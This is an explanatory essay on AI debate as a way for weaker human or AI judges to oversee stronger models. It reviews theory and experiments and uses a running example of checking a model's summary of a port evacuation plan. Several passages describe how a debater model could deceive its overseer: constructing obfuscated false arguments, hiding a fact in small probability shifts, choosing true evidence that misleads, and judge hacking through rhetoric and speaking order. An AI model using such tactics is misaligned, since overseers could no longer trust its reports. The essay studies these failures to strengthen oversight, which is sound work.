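The number of statements determines which problems the judge can decide. With none, the judge can decide only the problems it could solve alone, a class called P. With one, it can decide the problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them (NP). An objection adds another level, and a reply to the objection adds another. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time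 judge with which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

Such a judge does not need to read much of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge must inspect. Suppose that a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates can compute the answer. The defender writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's choice, the value of that gate and its two inputs, which takes

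$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits.

Both theorems, however, assume optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest critic therefore always knows which half of a false claim contains the error, however much computation it takes to find, but a real critic may not know. The theorems also assume that the judge never errs on the final claim, but an approver who already thinks that small boats are dangerous may side with the summarizer on step 27 whatever the standing rules require.

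There is also no guarantee that training produces optimal debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins. They call their complexity results analogies, but the results do show that a weak judge is not an obstacle in principle if the debaters are strong enough and the judge is reliable on small questions.

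### Obfuscated arguments

The critic of step 27 could see where the flaw was. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported debates in which the opponent often could not. People played the debaters and the judge, and many of the questions came from physics. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither the opponent nor the judge could find with reasonable effort, even if both debaters knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

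A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is enormously harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and offers two sub-claims, that no prime factor lies below some value $X$ and that none lies above it. The critic knows that at least one sub-claim is false, but to say which, it would have to learn something about the factors. If it could do this reliably at every split, it could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge what is suspicious about it. The false arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

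Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for the sub-claim, treats it as established and looks for another. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater therefore almost certainly has some false sub-claims that help its case, and it does not need to know which ones they are.

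The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long. A dishonest critic can respond to an honest argument by insisting that there must be an error somewhere. The judge then sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it holds and another who says it probably doesn't, just as when the argument is dishonest. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two cases apart, because those steps will very likely all be correct even in a dishonest argument.

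For the port plan, suppose the defender claims that the evacuation will end before the escorts run low on fuel, and supports this with 200 estimates of loading times, bus journeys and delays at the berths. An experienced critic expects the operation to overrun, as such operations often do, but every estimate looks reasonable. If one estimate is badly wrong, checking one at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it.

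Disputes about fidelity will more often resemble step 27, because the plan and the summary can be compared directly. Many disputes about soundness will resemble the fuel estimate. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of a claim even when they could not write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. The experts' confidence comes from having seen many cases.

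They did find remedies for simpler tricks. One is to save a copy of a debater when it makes an ambiguous statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy has no record of which part of the argument has since come under attack. For instance, a copy of the summarizer could explain what "standing rules" covers without any record that the dispute is about step 27. If its explanation contradicts the summarizer's statements in the debate, the critic can show both to the approver. But this method only exposes inconsistency, so it can miss an obfuscated argument that is consistent.

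For long arguments, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if checking steps at random would show whether it fails. That requires an argument that is short or that would fail only if it had many errors.

### Writing the argument out in full

To avoid obfuscation, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the defender to write out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, instead of revealing it piece by piece. The critic reads everything and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only a realistic (polynomial) amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument becomes.

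Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind documents like laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. An operation plan is similar. The defender of the port plan would have to justify each of the 40 steps from sources such as the orders, the law and the fuel records, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The critic would read the whole justification, which takes a model little compute, and the approver would check one passage.

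The protocol can also handle judgments that people disagree about and events that depend on chance. For a judgment, the defender states how likely a person is to agree with a step, for example 75 percent. If the critic disputes this, the judge polls people and compares the result with the defender's figure. If the argument needs a random event, each debater supplies a random number and the protocol combines the two, so neither debater can choose the outcome.

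The number of human judgments required is constant but not necessarily small. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human judgments even in a favorable case. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, so this figure does not predict how many judgments a real debate would need, but the theorem does not guarantee that a small number would be enough. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave some problems open, including what happens when the judges are wrong about some questions rather than merely divided.

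The larger limitation is the length of the argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of a computation that people can check may be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. This is unlikely to be a problem for the 40 steps of the port plan, but a complete argument that the evacuation will probably succeed might have to cover every way it could fail. A defender who doesn't write all of that out has to reveal the argument piece by piece again, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

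### Letting the critic estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a second protocol, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The defender breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the critic estimates how likely each one is to be true. The defender then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and it gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and human judgment settles the last round.

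Suppose a false argument has ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The critic gives each a 10 percent chance of being the false one. To gain anything, the defender must point to a bad estimate. It will most likely pick a true sub-claim, where the critic's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so it will gain very little. Under the older rules, the defender would probably have won because the critic could not find the flaw.

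A dishonest critic can do the same to an honest argument. If all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all ten, the critic can again give each a 10 percent chance of being false, which is only slightly off, and claim that the argument fails. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. An honest defender can be sure of winning only with an argument whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. For an approver, this is at least the safer way to fail, because the protocol rejects a true claim rather than accepting a false one.

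The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, which is enough for training a model but gives an approver little information about a single plan. The critic's winning strategy may depend on the defender's strategy in complicated ways. The amount of computation the critic needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. With 40 sub-claims at once, that factor would be $2^{120}$, or about $10^{36}$, so the defender has to split its argument into a few parts at a time. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

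### Sensitivity and random checks

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. The defender breaks its claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false.
2. An aggregation rule, which everyone agreed on beforehand, turns these marks into a verdict on the claim. If this does not match what the defender said, the defender loses.
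3. The critic calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in the marks. If the sensitivity, written $\rho$, is above an agreed limit, the defender loses.
4. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate repeats on it.
5. After $d$ rounds, the judge checks the one remaining claim.

Li and colleagues explain sensitivity with a claim that counts as true if a majority of published papers support it. The defender says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is in fact false, no more than half of them do, so at least a sixth of all papers must be ones that the defender wrongly counted as support. A critic who picks at random from the two thirds therefore hits a wrong one with a probability of at least

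$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The sensitivity is the inverse of this number, so $\rho = 4$. Ten independent picks would have about a 94 percent chance of exposing the defender. If the defender had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority. The critic would otherwise have to check all 50, but the protocol lets it object that the argument is too sensitive.

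The general definition gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$. Let $B$ stand for any set of sub-claims that would change the verdict if their marks were reversed. Every such set must have a total weight of at least 1, and $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every such } B.$$

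The critic picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the defender's verdict is wrong, the sub-claims it marked wrongly form one of the sets $B$, because correcting them would change the verdict. Their total weight is at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least $1/\rho$. The same holds in each later round. If no round exceeds the limit $\rho$, the defender loses with a probability of at least

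$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{d} = \rho^{-d}.$$

Repeating the debate somewhat more than $\rho^d$ times will very likely expose a false claim. This can take much less work than checking every claim at the bottom. If a claim rests on 99 sub-claims and each of those rests on 99 more, there are 9,801 claims at the bottom. With $\rho = 4$, a single run of two rounds has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false claim.

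The critic needs to know how the argument fits together, but not where the error is. Unlike the guarantee for estimates, this one holds for each individual question, which is what an approver needs. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

### Forty steps, all of which must be lawful

Li and colleagues do not discuss military plans, but one can apply their formula to the port plan. Take the claim "all 40 steps are lawful". Its aggregation rule is a conjunction: the claim is true only if every sub-claim is. The defender marks all 40 as true, and reversing any one of them would change the verdict. Each step therefore needs a weight of at least 1, and

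$$\rho = 40.$$

If step 27 is the only unlawful step, one random check has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it. An approver who reads ten different steps at random has a 1 in 4 chance. Splitting the plan into halves does not help, because a critic who has to guess which half is bad will be wrong half the time in each round. If the agreed limit on sensitivity were 4, the critic could object to the claim at once, so the defender would lose even if the whole plan were lawful.

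Other claims about the same plan would be much easier to check. Suppose the evacuation needs 30 buses and the defender says that 40 will be available. If the plan is in fact short of buses, at least 11 of the 40 must be unavailable, so a random check finds one of them with probability at least 11/40, and $\rho$ is about 3.6. The spare buses make this claim easy to check. The claim that the plan is lawful has no such margin, because one unlawful step makes the plan unlawful even if the other 39 are lawful. The claim that a summary has left out nothing that matters has no margin either.

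Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If a checker is to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whether or not there is a flaw, it needs at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

judgments. For the 40 steps, with one round and a 90 percent chance of being right, that is 32 judgments. Debate then saves little over reading the whole plan.

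This lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box. The checker can submit a step and learn whether a person would find it lawful, but not how the person decides, so the answer for step 26 doesn't help it predict the answer for step 27. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption, and going beyond $\rho^d$ would require relaxing it. They doubt that anyone could do so by examining human judgment the way one reads a program's code. Written rules may be a partial exception. If the standing rules require an officer to confirm every shot, a program could search the plan for steps that authorize fire without mentioning an officer.

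*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, offers a way to check a claim with one model instead of two. It does not work for the conjunction either. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method needs a computation that would still give the right answer if a small share of the judgments were wrong, or judgments with a special algebraic structure.

However, the bound counts the critic's and the approver's judgments together, and the critic's take little effort. A critic that can recognise an unlawful step can read all 40 steps, name step 27 and leave the approver only that step to check. The approver therefore saves work because the critic is good at finding flaws, and the rules of debate add a way to settle the argument afterwards. If the critic lacks that skill, as it may for a step whose lawfulness depends on how people in small boats will behave when frightened, the approver again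 has to read nearly everything.

### True statements, chosen by the debaters

Even if a debate always reached the right verdict, the debaters could still choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) examines this freedom. In its example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and could use many different pieces of evidence to do so. By choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, the debater can also lead the judge toward a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked about and the opponent has no reason to contest.

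Holland and colleagues analysed how a defender could convey a hidden fact through the doubly-efficient protocol, in which the defender reports a probability at every step and the critic disputes any report that is too far off. The defender shifts each report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden fact. Small enough shifts hardly change its chance of winning, but the information they carry accumulates. Over $T$ rounds with shifts of size $\Delta$, the amount that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until nothing is left to reveal.

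A partial remedy is to let the critic also challenge the average error over the last $W$ rounds. This exposes steady shifts that are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{W}$, but it gives the judge more work. It works because the shifts all go in the same direction. It would not stop a debater from choosing between two accurate pieces of evidence. The results are purely mathematical and measure what a transcript contains, so they do not show how far a real approver would be misled.

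Barnes and Christiano had met a version of the problem in debates between people, where a debater could make a series of correct claims whose overall implication was misleading. They added a question to each round about which of the two answers looks better given everything said in that round, so that the opponent could attack the implication directly. This helps when the implication bears on the question under debate, but in the bridge example the opponent would have nothing to attack because the implication does not bear on that question.

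Suppose the debate about the port plan is over whether the summary states the evacuation's timetable correctly, and it does. While defending the timetable, the summarizer mentions that hostile boats have delayed earlier evacuations, that the escorts can respond within a minute, and that delays cost lives. All of this may be true, and the summarizer wins, as it should. But the approver now sees small boats as a threat and quick fire as a safeguard, and hasn't heard about the fishing boat with a dead radio.

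Debate is also narrow by design. Irving and colleagues point out that good debaters follow a single line of argument and leave out other considerations, which is why the debate can be short. That would be enough for an approver who only had to accept or reject one claim. But the official who signs the port plan may have to defend it to a minister, change it if the weather changes, or decide whether an escort should hold its fire, and a correct verdict on the timetable is little help with those tasks.

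The approver can reduce the problem by choosing the questions. If the approver asks "Is the summary accurate?", the debaters can argue about whichever sentence they prefer. Asking "Under what conditions may anyone fire without asking a person first?" leads them to step 27, whether or not the summary mentions it. The approver would still benefit from reading the steps on either side of step 27 in the plan, since neither debater has an incentive to point out what those steps contain.

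## Debate in experiments with human and AI judges

Debate depends on the premise that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, even when the judge knows much less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues left this premise to be tested in experiments, and several research groups have since done so with people and AI models as judges. If the premise holds, the side with the right answer should win more often, and judges should answer more questions correctly after a debate than alone or after hearing a single adviser.

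The judges in these experiments were students, paid annotators, people recruited online and AI models, and none was an expert assessing a plan. They answered questions about short stories, puzzles, computer code and scientific claims, usually by choosing between two answers, so guessing would have made them right half the time. An officer with long experience of evacuations might judge plans more accurately than they would, or might just be more confident.

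### Consultancy as a comparison

In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and had the consultant defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions. They intended this as a worst case of training a model on human approval, which can teach the model to give wrong answers that sound right.

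An approver who questions the summarizer about its own summary is in a similar position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. In the port example, the summarizer chooses which steps to mention, and nobody else is there to bring up step 27.

But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right in only 50 percent of sessions. A real summarizer is presumably right much more often. If nine summaries in ten are faithful, an approver who believes all of them is right 90 percent of the time, and a debate would have to improve on that figure. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for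 this reason. They also tested open consultancy, a fairer version in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

### When the judge cannot see the text

The most encouraging results come from experiments that hid a text from the judge. Michael's team recruited 19 people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, but with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. The table gives the share of questions that the judges answered correctly.

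| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In 2023, debate brought no gain with GPT-4 because the model argued poorly. It quoted less from the story than people did and often repeated quotations. It was also less convincing than people when defending a wrong answer. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when an AI consultant did this, but only 60 percent when a person did.

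Khan and colleagues provide the clearest support for the premise. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Persuasive skill therefore seems to help judges find the right answer only when an opponent has the same skill.

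Research on one-sided persuasion supports the same conclusion. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people of false claims roughly as well as true ones when those people had little confidence in their own view. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. An approver who has not read the plan has little reason to be confident about what it contains.

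Michael and colleagues also found that in 52 percent of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies between people, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who knows the text well can prevent this by quoting the evidence. The debates also required little reading, since the judges saw only about 3.5 percent of the story on average.

An approver who has read only the summary is in roughly the same position as these judges. If the summarizer claims that the escorts follow standing rules, the critic can quote step 27. For this to work as it did in the experiments, software would have to confirm that the quotation appears in the plan, which is easy when the plan is a text file.

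### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI models in every role. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all kinds of questions. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was also more accurate with a debate than alone. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Debate even lowered accuracy on the text-only questions when the judge was the same model as the debaters. This suggests that much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments came from the debaters finding the relevant passages for the judge.

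An approver needs that help when the dispute is about fidelity. Checking whether the summary reports the 60-second rule requires a passage the approver hasn't seen. In a dispute about soundness, everyone in the debate may know what step 27 requires and still disagree about whether a frightened crew could answer a hail within a minute. No quotation from the plan settles this, so the discouraging results from experiments without hidden text are the better guide.

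In the experiments with hidden articles, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the article, which is another reason for an approver to read a disputed step in the plan itself.

Kenton's team also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent argues for the other. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong answer but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. On the hidden-article questions, the model preferred the right answer 88 percent of the time, so judges were more accurate overall when they heard only the consultant.

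An approver may still prefer debate, because signing a faulty summary can do more harm than sending back a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 summaries hide a serious fault. After questioning the summarizer alone, an approver signs 9 of the 10 faulty summaries and sends back 2 of the 90 good ones, making 11 mistakes. After debates, the approver signs 5 faulty summaries and sends back 13 good ones, making 18 mistakes. Debate stops four more faulty plans but causes 11 more delays. Those delays may be justified if one of the four plans contains step 27.

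### What the critic has to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested an arrangement closer to the one an approver would use. One model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see all the information. The paper compared this debate with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with.

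Debate raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The scores give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. These two conditions did not hold in the other two pairings. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, judges did their own checking in 82 percent of a sample of correct verdicts when they heard only the defender, but in 31 percent after a full debate.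 The critic's presence seems to have made these judges less careful. With only five pairings, it is at best a well-supported hypothesis that success depends on these two conditions.

When the researchers removed the rebuttals and left only the answer and the critic's opening statement, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Kenton's team likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. These results are some evidence against the argument that debate improves on a single critique because the other side can reply.

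One likely reason is that the critics in these tasks seldom invented faults. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, so the defender had few bad objections to rebut. AI reviewers of long documents do raise false objections, such as claiming that something is missing when it is there, and a reply could correct these. Human judges may also need the extra round more than AI judges do. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's debates between people, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other.

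The least demanding arrangement for the approver that these results support is a summary, one independent critique and a check of the critic's claims against the plan. A further exchange can wait until the summarizer disputes a point that the approver can't settle by looking it up.

### Judges who already hold a view

The judges of the science-fiction stories began with almost no opinion because they had never read the stories, but an approver usually has some opinion about the operation and may hold it strongly.

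In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs on the subject and half with skeptical ones. Each judge assessed several factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The judges gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The debaters and consultants cited sources, and the judges could ask questions.

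Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates but slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy with a consultant fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent. Skeptical judges improved in both procedures, with no significant difference between the two.

The consultancies, in which the consultant had no opponent, also show that consultants were more persuasive when they were right but still often misled judges. Judges who started out wrong ended up with the right answer 75 percent of the time when the consultant was right, while judges who started out right gave up the right answer 51 percent of the time when the consultant was wrong. In the port example, an officer who suspects that the firing rule is too loose, and who takes this worry only to the summarizer, runs the same risk of being talked out of a correct belief.

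Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three short turns. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence them.

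Among people who read a debate, accuracy in judging the debated statements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant increase. Among those who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although their confidence increased. The debate group's final score was not far above guessing, and the group had more room to improve because it started well below that level. Each condition had about a hundred people, so chance alone could produce the nine-point gap between the two final scores.

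In another condition, the researchers followed the debate with a question about a different point within the same topic. Someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4 percent, almost the same as on the debated point, but again not clearly better than chance. If this result holds up, a debate about one step of a plan might correct an approver's broader understanding of the plan. However, the questions depended on facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether judges can cope with obfuscated arguments.

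A judge's confidence after a debate gives some indication of whether the verdict is right. In Carro's experiments, people who had read debates were right in 61 percent of all verdicts and in 75 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up only about a quarter of the total. If these results are any guide, an approver who feels sure after a debate may still be wrong a quarter of the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both procedures, particularly when they put their confidence above 80 percent, but less so after debates. An approver who still feels unsure after a debate has a good reason to send the plan to someone who will read it.

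### AI models as judges

AI judges, which would save time if they replaced the human approver, gave mixed results in Carro's experiments. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Three other commercial models either hardly changed or changed by amounts that could be chance.

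Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debaters. In the hidden-text experiments, AI judges couldn't have known the answer beforehand, and debate helped them a great deal. A model judging a debate about an unpublished plan would be closer to the judges in the hidden-text experiments, at least when the question is whether the summary matches the plan.

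The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Of the Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief, 13 percent chose the right statement before the debate and 8 percent afterwards, so the debate seems to have strengthened that belief. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 4 to 20 percent. These judges had instructions both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and that conflict may explain some of the failures.

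Rahman's team had better results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. After debates, these judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1 percent for people. It is unclear why a persona should help, and Carro's contrasting results make it unwise to rely on one. Anyone who wants an AI model to judge debates about plans should first test that model on plans with planted flaws.

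### Rhetoric and speaking order

A model can also learn to win debates by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how well such tactics work on people. In their debates, two models each accused a different suspect in a detective story, one guilty and one innocent. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to lean on an early impression, argue at greater length, use specialist jargon or commit logical fallacies. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Then 369 people each read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

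Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used the device (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2 points). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study does not show which one an approver should watch for.

The design pushes this figure up in two ways. First, the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it, so ordinary rhetoric probably has less effect, although training a model to win debates would also favor rhetoric that works. Second, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant, as it could in a live debate. Doing so might help. Participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48 percent of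 the time, compared with 63 percent for the other participants, but only 30 percent identified it.

Speaking order may matter even more. Participants named the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. They sided with the first speaker in about 60 percent of cases, whether or not it was right. Overall they found the culprit only about half the time, so the side accusing the real culprit had almost no advantage. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing as the rival suspect the innocent person readers most often suspected. The experiment also used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap between 63 and 41 percent.

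If the order effect is real, it favors the summarizer, since an approver reads the summary before any criticism of it. A simple way to reverse the order would be to have the approver read the critic's list of the plan's most dangerous steps first, and then see how the summary describes them.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to favor information that fits what they already believe, a habit called confirmation bias. In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the model being checked prefers. An approver does know, because the summary is the model's answer, and also knows that the summarizer is usually right.

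Recchia and colleagues built these conditions into the first of their two studies, in which people questioned a model that was right on three of every four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent before the questioning to 71 percent afterwards, slightly below the 75 percent they would have reached by accepting all of the model's answers.

The half who had first read arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate, moved less toward the model's answer than the others. They reached 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the planned tests did not confirm this difference. As in open debate with AI judges, the opposing argument helped mainly when the model was wrong.

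An experienced approver may know things the model does not, an advantage these participants lacked. For example, an officer who has run an evacuation may know that fishermen in a particular port rarely carry radios. Recchia's team reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had this kind of knowledge. But the advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it doesn't help with what a plan says on a page the officer hasn't opened.

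### Juries

Several judges can correct one another's mistakes if they are right more often than not and err independently. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$, a majority of them is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

This is about 65 percent for $p = 0.6$ and about 35 percent for $p = 0.4$, so a jury is less accurate than a single member when each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

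The results for human juries in Carro's experiments roughly fit this arithmetic. The researchers didn't run a separate experiment with juries. They reanalyzed the answers of individual people who had judged debates, grouping them and counting their votes, with more weight for those who were more confident. The weighted vote was right 45.8 percent of the time before the debates and 65.3 percent afterwards, the best result of any procedure with human judges. An unweighted vote went from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

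Letting the judges talk to each other did not make their verdicts more accurate. People who discussed their verdicts in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. If three officers check a summary, each should probably read the debate alone and write down a verdict and a confidence level before they talk.

Juries of AI models worked less well. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right (26 percent of the time) than when they were wrong (18 percent). Requiring a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models, from 58 to 64 percent, but the researchers had also given these judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Panels of seven were no more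 accurate than panels of three.

*SLMJury* (2026) found much the same for small models judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

A human jury also takes officers' time, which can be easy to overlook in experiments with volunteers. Three officers who each spend 15 minutes on a debate about the port plan use 45 minutes in total, enough for one of them to read all 40 steps. Juries make more sense for plans that nobody could read in the time available, or for questions that reading the text does not settle, such as whether a rule is too dangerous.

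### Checklists and contradictions

Checklists are another possible remedy. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have proposed them for judges in court, and suggest that people who judge AI debates could assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding. They did not test this. In their study, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Directing people to physical evidence might therefore help, but those who had solved the case may simply have had better evidence to cite.

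In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a list of points to research, similar to a checklist, did not make people more accurate. 106 freelancers each checked a model's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, spending about 20 minutes online per question. Half of them were given the list, which was ranked by importance. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it. When the model's answer was wrong, experts had confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a layperson in the right direction, but often most of the points were not.

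The model that gave the answer had also written the list, which may be part of the problem. For the port plan, officers who know where such plans go wrong could write the list instead. Their questions might include who may open fire, on what evidence, and whether a person has to confirm it. The approver would look up each answer in the plan before reading the summary's sentence on the subject. Nobody has tested such a list in an AI debate.

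Some participants who questioned the model in Recchia's first experiment succeeded by looking for contradictions. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer although the model had given a wrong one before the experiment. In 20, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, had pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways, or both.

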